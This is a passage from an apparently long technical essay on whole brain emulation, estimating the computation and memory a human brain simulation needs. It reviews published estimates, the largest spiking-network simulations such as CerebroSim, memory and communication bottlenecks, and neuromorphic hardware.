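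Simulations support this reply. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, researchers added a tiny amount of noise to a network that infers the causes of its inputs. The spikes shifted noticeably, but the network's accuracy hardly changed. With 30 times as much noise, the activity looked completely different, but the errors rose only modestly. The network's answer depended on patterns across many cells, which persisted when individual spikes shifted.

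The amount of noise in the brain is harder to determine. Neuroscientists often estimate it from how much a cell's response varies when they repeat a stimulus, but some of that variation comes from things they haven't controlled. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked exactly when a mouse's whiskers touched an object. With touch timing accounted for, the cells' responses varied much less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. A copy of such a region could make only small errors before they exceeded the region's own noise. Irregular firing does not prove that a region is noisy, either. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow deterministic rules yet produce spike trains that look random and differ from trial to trial.

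Small disturbances don't always get lost in the brain's background activity. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* describes experiments in which researchers used light to add spikes to single neurons in awake mice. Each time, a widespread response quickly followed, and the researchers could identify the stimulated neuron from it.

The noise reply also works much better for random errors than for consistent ones. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 20%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.6% in the total. If the model instead makes every input 5% too strong, the total is 5% too high, which is about eight times worse even though each error is smaller. Such a bias could keep a region overactive, and the same bias in a plasticity rule would push its synapses in the wrong direction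 for as long as the copy ran.

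## Estimates of the computation the human brain would require

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' survey of published estimates, lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about biology. The highest figure, for example, assumes that microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells, compute by switching state every nanosecond. The estimates also differ in what they measure. Some are of the computation needed to run a model of the brain's parts, and others are of the computation needed to do everything a brain can do, by any method.

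Matching a brain's abilities may take far less computation than copying its parts, but Moravec pointed out that someone then has to find the more efficient programs.

### A worked calculation

The cheapest model that spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put its cost at 4 to 40 operations for each millisecond of simulated time. For all the neurons in a human brain, this comes to

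8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 1,000 milliseconds × 4 to 40 operations ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

or about 3 petaflops at most.

The synapses cost much more, because there are over a thousand of them for every neuron. Take 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range. Suppose the program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, and that an update takes ten operations, enough to let the synapse's effect rise and fade and to add it to the receiving neuron's input. Then the synapses need

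10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 steps × 10 operations = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

This is 10 exaflops, at least 3,000 times as much as the neurons.

Most of that arithmetic achieves very little. If a neuron fires about once a second, each of its synapses receives one spike in 10,000 steps, and the effect of the spike fades within milliseconds. An event-driven program does the synapse's arithmetic only when a spike arrives:

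10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 operations = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The fading follows a known curve, so the program can skip the steps in between and directly calculate how much of the last spike's effect remains. With this shortcut, the synapses take about as much computation as the neurons.

The reduction in computation depends on how often neurons fire. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. This is lower than most recordings suggest, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Keeping track of events also adds overhead, which can cancel much of the gain in a dense, active network.

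Using more detailed neuron models changes how the computation is divided between neurons and synapses. The table multiplies the computation per neuron in several models by the brain's 86 billion neurons. The counts for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models come from Izhikevich, and the last two rows use Carlsmith's rough estimates for the rat pyramidal cell that Beniaguev's team studied.

| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
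| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network imitating a pyramidal cell | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The compartment model it imitates | about 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁴ |

Five-compartment neurons need half an exaflop. The synapses still need about 20 times as much computation as the neurons if the program updates every synapse at every step, but the neurons need 500 times as much as the synapses if it is event-driven. The neurons can't easily be made event-driven too, because the variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change continuously and no simple formula lets a program jump ahead to the next spike. Synapses are commonly said to need most of the computation, which is true of time-based simulations but true of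 event-driven ones only when the neurons are very simple.

The last two rows probably overstate the compute those models would need, since they treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most human neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, with few synapses. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex needed the seven-layer network, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, still 30 times the 10 exaflops estimated for time-based synapses.

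### Memory and the 2025 estimates

Synapses would take up almost all of the simulation's memory. A standard 32-bit number occupies four bytes, so each number stored per synapse adds 0.4 petabytes. A simple synapse might need three numbers, one for its strength and two for the rise and fall of its effect, which makes 1.2 petabytes. Two more for short-term weakening and strengthening bring the total to 2 petabytes. Recording where each connection ends adds another 0.45 petabytes. The neurons take up only 7 terabytes, even with five compartments per neuron and four variables per compartment.

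These results are close to the published ones. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten operations per synapse is a round guess, and researchers have studied the cost of synapse models much less than that of neuron models.

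Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 5 to 10 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse, roughly a thousandth of the human figures. They also report about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse brain and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, or about 2.2 × 10¹¹ synapses in total. At the rates used above, these would need 22 petaflops, which is two to four times their estimate, a normal difference for such calculations.

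The 2025 estimates cover two scenarios. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken with repeated use and then recover. Neither includes neuromodulation, glia or any lasting change in synapses, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the complex scenario is not an upper limit, since a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. They count only the arithmetic in the equations and exclude the performance lost when chips wait for data.

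Some of the missing biology might take little computation to add. For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations each time a spike reaches a synapse. At one spike per second, this comes to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a small fraction of what simulating five-compartment neurons requires. He similarly argues that neuromodulators might add little, because they are mostly slow and act on whole groups of cells. For some of these chemicals, one nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. A program could update such signals rarely and share the result among many neurons.

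The argument concerns only the compute needed to run a model. A process can take little compute to simulate and still be essential and very hard to measure. The argument may also underestimate the compute required. Eve Marder, who studied the crab's stomach rhythm, told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the nervous system interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly for convenience. If a slow chemical process had to be updated as often as the voltage, it could take as much compute as the fast ones.

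### The 2008 table and its forecasts

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for a much wider range of levels of detail. They multiplied the number of things to track by the operations each would need per time step and the number of time steps per second. They extended trends in computer prices and speeds to forecast when $1 million would buy a large enough machine, with separate forecasts for ordinary computers and supercomputers.

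| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology: compartments and ion channels | 10²² | 10 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome: 100 chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2087 | 2044 |
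| Proteome: 1,000 proteins and other chemicals | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 2093 | 2048 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | 2119 | 2063 |

The computation grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ from the first row to the last. Tracking every molecule individually would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Even the range that most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop favoured, from spiking neurons to the metabolome, covers a factor of ten million.

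The figures are rough, and at least one contains an arithmetic error. Carlsmith noticed that the row for spiking neurons gives 10¹⁸, although its assumptions of 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹. The electrophysiology row is 20,000 times higher than the total for five-compartment neurons, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron 10,000 compartments. They also assumed 1,000 operations per compartment every tenth of a millisecond, whereas Izhikevich counted 120.

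The supercomputer column in Sandberg and Bostrom's table starts from Roadrunner, which reached a petaflop in 2008. Elsewhere in the roadmap they price that machine at about $100 million, so the column makes more sense as a forecast for the largest machines than for what $1 million would buy. On that reading, it was only slightly too optimistic, because supercomputers reached an exaflop in the early 2020s instead of 2019. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 exaflops in 2024, so each tenfold increase since Roadrunner had taken about five years, compared with the 3.7 that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. If that slower pace continued, the largest supercomputers would reach 10²² FLOP/s around 2043, ten years later than in the table.

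The supercomputer forecast was badly wrong at its stated price of $1 million. Machines of El Capitan's class cost around $600 million, so $1 million bought roughly 3 petaflops in 2024, less than 1/300 of an exaflop.

The forecast based on ordinary computers, that $1 million would buy a petaflop in 2023, turned out to be too cautious. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip for AI, performed up to 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost about $10,000, so $1 million already bought ten petaflops. These are low-precision operations, which are cheaper than the 64-bit ones used in supercomputer rankings but probably precise enough to simulate a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned in a footnote that graphics chips might bring such a jump.

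*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) was least accurate about memory. It predicted that processing power would be the harder requirement to meet, and projected that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8 petabytes needed for a spiking model. The supercomputer El Capitan cost hundreds of times that much and has 5.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold in 20 years while memory grew 540-fold. They now consider memory, and the links that carry data between chips, to be tighter constraints than arithmetic.

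### Matching what the brain does

Another group of estimates concerns the brain's abilities. Moravec based his on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As he explains on Edge, the retina checks each of about a million image points for a still or moving edge roughly ten times a second, and an efficient vision program needs over 100 calculations to make the same check. This gives

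10⁶ points × 10 checks per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as demanding, and so arrived at 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had tried the same method with different assumptions in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He supposed that the retina repeats its calculation 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁰ additions per second. But he scaled up by the number of nerve cells, which made the brain only 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second for the whole brain.

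Merkle also counted synapses. If 10¹⁵ synapses each handle ten impulses a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. He checked this figure against the brain's energy supply. In an insulated axon, a nerve impulse jumps about a millimetre at a time between gaps in the insulation, and Merkle calculated that each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If 10 of the brain's 25 watts power these jumps, there can be at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. He guessed that an impulse meets about one synapse per millimetre, so the same limit applies to synaptic operations. This limit is a fifth of his count, which suggests that ten impulses a second is too many. Merkle's overall estimate was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

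The retina is among the best understood pieces of nervous tissue, but estimates of the computation it performs still differ widely. Moravec's estimate covers only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day. Carlsmith estimated that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output better than simpler models do would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use. The resulting estimates for the brain are 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks.

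Carlsmith collects Kurzweil's estimates of both kinds. For the brain's functions, Kurzweil extrapolated from a program that locates sounds the way the auditory system does and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A simulation of part of the cerebellum suggested 10¹⁵. For the neocortex, he multiplied 300 million pattern recognisers by 100 cycles per second and 3,000 calculations per cycle, which gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

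For a copy detailed enough to preserve someone's personality, Kurzweil based his estimate on individual connections. He assumed 10¹⁴ of them, each able to act 200 times a second, and allowed 1,000 calculations per action to cover the complicated behaviour of dendrites. This gives about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. By his numbers, copying a brain takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as matching its abilities.

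### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough of these estimates. He tried to determine how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can, assuming the right software already existed.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method based on the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so he counts the operations needed to reproduce those signals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Adding the effect of one spike to a neuron's voltage takes one operation, and he allows up to 100 in case the synapse does something more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same range covers simulating the neurons themselves with models as complex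 as the one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model.

Dendrites are the main reason this range might be too low. In Carlsmith's example, adding up a point neuron's 1,000 inputs and then calculating whether it fires takes 1,010 operations. If ten dendritic branches each transform their own share of the inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, so there can't be more of these transformations than inputs, and the total can grow at most 11-fold. But this limit holds only if the program processes every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's range assumes that it processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. Under that assumption, recalculating 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a similar factor. His range therefore depends heavily on the program being able to skip inactive synapses and branches.

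Carlsmith's functional method starts from a task that software already does, image recognition. The network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. To scale this up, Carlsmith guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to recognise images as well as people do. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", lead to a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also discusses the retina, but gives it less weight.

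A third method uses a physical limit. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, holds that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the disorder that disappears from the memory has to reappear in its surroundings. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

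Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because different inputs can give the same result, as when 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5. If every operation erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with today's designs for multiplying circuits.

This doesn't strictly prove that 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. In theory, a system can do long calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain might do things that ordinary arithmetic can imitate only with a very large number of operations. Several of Carlsmith's experts were still confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of operations needed to match it. Cells are warm, wet and noisy, so they are unlikely to be close to the maximum efficiency that physics allows.

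The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano's version suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts' version gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming that brains have the same ratio of computation to communication as supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%. These are one person's careful judgements, and he notes that neuroscientists have no consensus. The upper figure seems safer because several unrelated arguments give lower estimates. The lower figure assumes that neurons are fairly simple and that inactive synapses require no computation.

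### Why copying can cost more

Carlsmith uses the V100 chip to illustrate the difference between simulating a system's parts and matching its performance. Engineers who found a V100 and had no idea how it worked might decide to simulate its 20 billion transistors. At one operation per transistor for each of the chip's billion cycles per second, they would need 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip itself delivers. The simulated 6502 also ran far slower than the original chip, even on a processor with about a thousand times its clock speed.

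The brain itself may also waste computation. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. Carlsmith cites research suggesting that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can reflect only about ten independent variables. Software could store ten numbers and update them directly. Brains also evolved with slow cells, limited space and little energy, and could never be redesigned from scratch. An engineer with faster parts might get the same results with far fewer steps.

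But only somebody who knew which ten variables mattered could write that software. People who copy the brain because they don't understand it have to simulate all the neurons. The lower estimates of Moravec and Kurzweil are therefore of little use for estimating how much compute brute-force simulation needs, though modellers might reduce that amount to some extent by trial and error, as Beniaguev's team did with its pyramidal cell.

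The same comparison can be made for a single region, the human primary visual cortex, which Carlsmith estimates has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. That share of Moravec's 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain is 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², a small fraction of what one V100 can do. Scaling directly from the retina by number of neurons gives a figure about 100 times lower. If the region also has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's synapses, a time-based simulation with the simplest neurons would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 300 to 3,000 V100s running at full speed, and 3 to 90 terabytes of memory. One V100 could do the arithmetic for an event-driven simulation, but the simulation would need just as much memory.

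### The largest machines, and the cost of fitting

In 2023 Google trained a language model on 50,944 of its own chips, which had a combined peak of just over 10 exaflops. The simplest time-based simulation of a human brain would require about the same. xAI's Colossus cluster, built in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could in theory exceed 100 exaflops, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 80 gigabytes per chip, it has 8 petabytes of fast memory. The simulation would use about a tenth of Colossus's computing power but up to three-eighths of its memory. The largest AI data centres of 2026 are several times bigger.

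More detailed models remain out of reach. Replacing every neuron with the seven-layer network would require about 17 clusters like Colossus. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology model would require 100, and their metabolome model 100,000. All these comparisons use peak speeds, which real simulations don't approach.

These totals cover running a finished model, and finding its parameters would take additional computation. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much, because it depends on the model, the data and the search method, and there are no established benchmarks. AI gives some idea of how much more computation finding parameters can take than running the model. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

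For a brain model, suppose that researchers had 15 hours of recordings, as Wang's team had for its mice, and that the fit required simulating them 1,000 times. At 10 exaflops per simulated second, this would take

54,000 seconds × 1,000 runs × 10¹⁹ operations = 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations

Colossus would need two months at its theoretical peak speed. Methods that calculate how to improve every parameter at once also run the calculation backwards, which might triple the time. Researchers could save a lot of computation by fitting each type of cell separately before connecting them, as builders of detailed models often do, but they would still have to adjust the whole network afterwards.

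Under the same assumptions, Colossus would take between 5 hours and two days to fit a model of the primary visual cortex alone. The fit would require 15 hours of recordings from all the neurons of a human visual cortex, which nobody has.

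## The largest simulations so far and the machines they needed

Several teams have already simulated networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain. They used very simple neurons and connected most of them at random, so the simulations don't show whether copying a brain region would work. They do show what a network of that size needs from a real computer, whereas the estimates so far assumed ideal ones.

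| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Simple spiking neurons | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Simple spiking neurons, learning synapses | Dawn, 147,456 processors | about 12,000 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Neurons of a planned chip | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 1,542 |
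| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point neurons | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | — |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | — |

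Eugene Izhikevich finished his human-sized simulation in October 2005, using a cluster of 27 ordinary processors that took 50 days to compute one second of simulated time. He reported in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* that the network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in living brains. He then asked why he had done it, since he had always been more interested in the smallest, simplest and slowest brain that would still be intelligent. This version of the model had no plasticity, according to an institute text reproduced in Gruber's *large brain simulations* (2013).

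IBM's 2012 network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with over a thousand in the brain. The 2013 simulation on Japan's K computer was mainly a test of what the machine and its software could handle, according to Medical Design Briefs' *supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation*.

Better software later let the K computer run larger simulations much faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) includes two of the machine's runs in a survey of earlier work. One had 11.1 trillion synapses and took 2,481 seconds per simulated second. The other, by Jun Igarashi and colleagues, had 24.5 trillion synapses and took 322 seconds per simulated second on three-quarters as many nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). Igarashi's team based the connections on the distance between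 neurons, which can keep most of the communication between nearby nodes.

Lu's team based a human-sized network on brain scans. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave the amount of grey matter in each 3-millimetre cube of the brain, and the team assigned neurons to match. Diffusion imaging, which detects how water moves along bundles of axons, gave the probability of a connection between any two cubes. The program then drew the individual connections at random. The simulation took 65 seconds per simulated second when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The team reduced the computation by giving each neuron in the cerebellum only 100 inputs and by updating the network once a millisecond, a tenth as often as most simulations do.

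The mouse cortex simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had far fewer neurons than CerebroSim but modeled each in far more detail. Its network has 86 connected regions, and its builders hope to use it to study how damage spreads in diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each second, Fugaku did about 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron as LineShine did for CerebroSim. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that the run was "a technical milestone" and gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable.

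### CerebroSim

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine had become the world's top-ranked machine in June 2026 with a speed of 2.198 exaflops, as reported in Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). The simulation used 18,432 of its 22,680 nodes and sustained 24.44 petaflops. Each node can in theory reach 120.6 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), so the nodes' combined peak was

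18,432 × 120.6 teraflops ≈ 2,220 petaflops

and the simulation reached 1.1% of it. In the ranking test, which consists of solving an enormous set of linear equations, LineShine reaches about 80% of its peak.

The network wouldn't fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, so this minimum comes to

4,608 × 576 gigabytes ≈ 2.7 petabytes

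Feng's team seem to have changed the number of nodes by factors of two, so the network probably needs between 1.3 and 2.7 petabytes. This fits the 1 to 3 petabytes Zanichelli and colleagues estimated a year earlier.

CerebroSim's slowdown factor is unknown, because Feng and colleagues report that the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds but don't say how much brain activity it simulated. That can't be worked out from the total of about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations alone, because the number of operations per simulated second depends on the program. The run would have covered 7 seconds of activity if the program updated every synapse at every step, which takes an estimated 10¹⁹ operations per simulated second. It would have covered about five hours if the program was event-driven, which might take only about 4 × 10¹⁵.

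Feng's team used three methods to make the network fit and run.

The first speeds up communication. The simulator runs as 16 separate processes on each node, and the average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others. These messages average 357 bytes, but the links between nodes approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages going the same way and passes them through intermediate nodes, which sort and regroup them. Spikes in the model take an average of 76 time steps to travel along axons, so a message can cross the network while the processors do other work, as long as it arrives before the spike is due. Compared with standard communication routines, this method made the whole program 59% to 262% faster.

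The second method prevents conflicts between threads, which run at the same time and share the work of a process. If two threads add input to the same neuron at once, one can overwrite the other's result. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which slow the program by making one thread wait for another. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread. Every thread checks all the incoming spikes but processes only the synapses onto its own neurons, so two threads never update the same neuron.

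The third method saves memory and has two parts. When a spike arrives, a process has to look up which of its own neurons the sender connects to. An index with an entry for every neuron in the brain would need 344 gigabytes per process even at four bytes per entry, and the 16 processes on a node share only 576 gigabytes. CerebroSim therefore leaves senders with no targets in a process out of that process's index. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use by 35%.

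The other part is to regenerate synapses instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 21.8% in the same test. A pseudo-random number generator produces numbers that look random, but always in the same sequence for a given starting number, called a seed. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim derives a seed from the neuron's identity and some other labels, then uses it to generate the neuron's list of targets, with the strength and delay of each connection. The program generates the same list every time the neuron fires, so it doesn't have to store the list.

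Izhikevich used this method in 2005, regenerating synapses when they were needed instead of storing them. Storing even one byte for each of his 10¹⁵ synapses would have taken 37 terabytes per processor, which was not feasible. In Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021), the computer scientist James Knight credits him with pioneering the method when computers were still too slow for it to be widely adopted. Knight and Nowotny revived it in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, using graphics chips, which can do the extra arithmetic quickly.

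Regenerating connections from a seed works only if the model doesn't use measured connections and its connections never change. No short formula produces the connections of a real connectome, so the program would have to store them. If learning changes a synapse's strength, the program also has to store the new value. A faithful copy of a brain region would therefore lose most of the savings from the method that runs a human-sized network on the least hardware.

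### Why memory and communication set the limit

CerebroSim's 1% of peak performance is fairly typical. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops on a machine capable of more than 400. Even the fastest stage of Lu's simulation reached only about 0.15 teraflops per chip, against a peak of 9.

These low figures have a lot to do with how hardware has developed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed therefore grows by a factor of about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29. Computer scientists call this gap the memory wall.

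Memory bandwidth limits brain simulations more than most programs because they do so little with each number they fetch. Suppose that processing one spike at one synapse means reading ten bytes, for the target and strength of the connection, and then doing ten operations. A LineShine node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fast memory, so at one operation per byte it could do at most 8 teraflops of this work, or 7% of its peak. In practice it does worse, because most of its memory is slower and a neuron's targets are scattered across that memory. Solving linear equations is much more efficient, because the program can use each number many times after fetching it.

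Communication between processors also takes more memory as networks grow. A processor has to check whether each incoming spike targets any of its own neurons. Markus Diesmann, a developer of the simulation program NEST, told R&D World that an efficient check takes one bit of memory per processor for every neuron in the whole network. For 86 billion neurons, that is nearly 11 gigabytes on every processor, however few neurons it simulates. Each node of the K computer had 16 gigabytes in total. CerebroSim's shortened index is one way to avoid this requirement.

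Realistic wiring makes the traffic between chips worse. Lu and colleagues compared their brain-based network with an artificial one of the same size, in which each cube connected to only two neighbours. The artificial network ran much faster because each chip had to send its spikes to at most two others. In the brain-based network, some cubes also had up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so some chips were overloaded while the rest waited. Assigning strongly connected neurons to the same chip helped but didn't remove the difference.

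More efficient software can still make larger networks possible. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of NEST in which each graphics chip builds its own part of the network without communicating with the others. For a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, this cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation ran at about the same speed as before, roughly 15 times slower than real time. The team project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. They tested the program on up to 1,024 chips and estimated the memory needed for larger networks from partial trials.

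Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in simulating networks of point neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that memory speed and communication delays limited every type of model it examined, from point neurons to neurons with many compartments, even though one might expect detailed neurons to use the chips better because they need more arithmetic for every spike.

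At 1% of its theoretical peak, a machine like xAI's Colossus would deliver about one exaflop, so even the simplest time-based simulation of a human brain would run ten times slower than real time. Fitting such a model to 15 hours of recordings, estimated earlier to take two months of computing, would take 17 years. A time-based program might do somewhat better than 1%, since it updates everything in a regular order. CerebroSim's figure is also low partly because the program is well written and skips unnecessary arithmetic.

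### Neuromorphic machines

Engineers have also built computers modelled on nervous systems, called neuromorphic machines. Conventional computers keep memory and processors apart and constantly move data between them. A neuromorphic chip typically puts small amounts of memory next to many simple circuits that act as neurons, and it computes mainly when spikes arrive. This design directly addresses the memory wall and uses very little power.

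IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but supplying 100 trillion synapses would take about 780, so memory for synapses is still the scarce resource.

Specialized hardware can also be very fast. In *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022) used IBM's INC-3000, a machine built from reconfigurable chips, to simulate the circuit of a small patch of cortex. Such speeds would be most useful for studying learning.

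Neuromorphic machines have a drawback for brute-force simulation because they suit simple neurons best, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to make event-driven. A designer who builds a neuron model into a chip also has to decide which biological details matter before anybody knows, and can't change the equations as quickly as a modeller using a conventional computer.

### The dispute over a cat-sized brain

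IBM's 2009 run led to a public quarrel about what a simulation's size proves. In their summary, quoted in KurzweilAI's *The cat is out of the bag* (2009), the researchers stated that the simulations "exceed the scale of the cat cortex". Berkeley Lab, which had taken part, headlined its announcement *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*.

Within days, Henry Markram called the cat claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. His Blue Brain project was using an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of rat cortex down to the level of ion channels. He complained that IBM's neurons were points without branches or detailed ion channels, and that a network of them was nowhere near a cat's brain.

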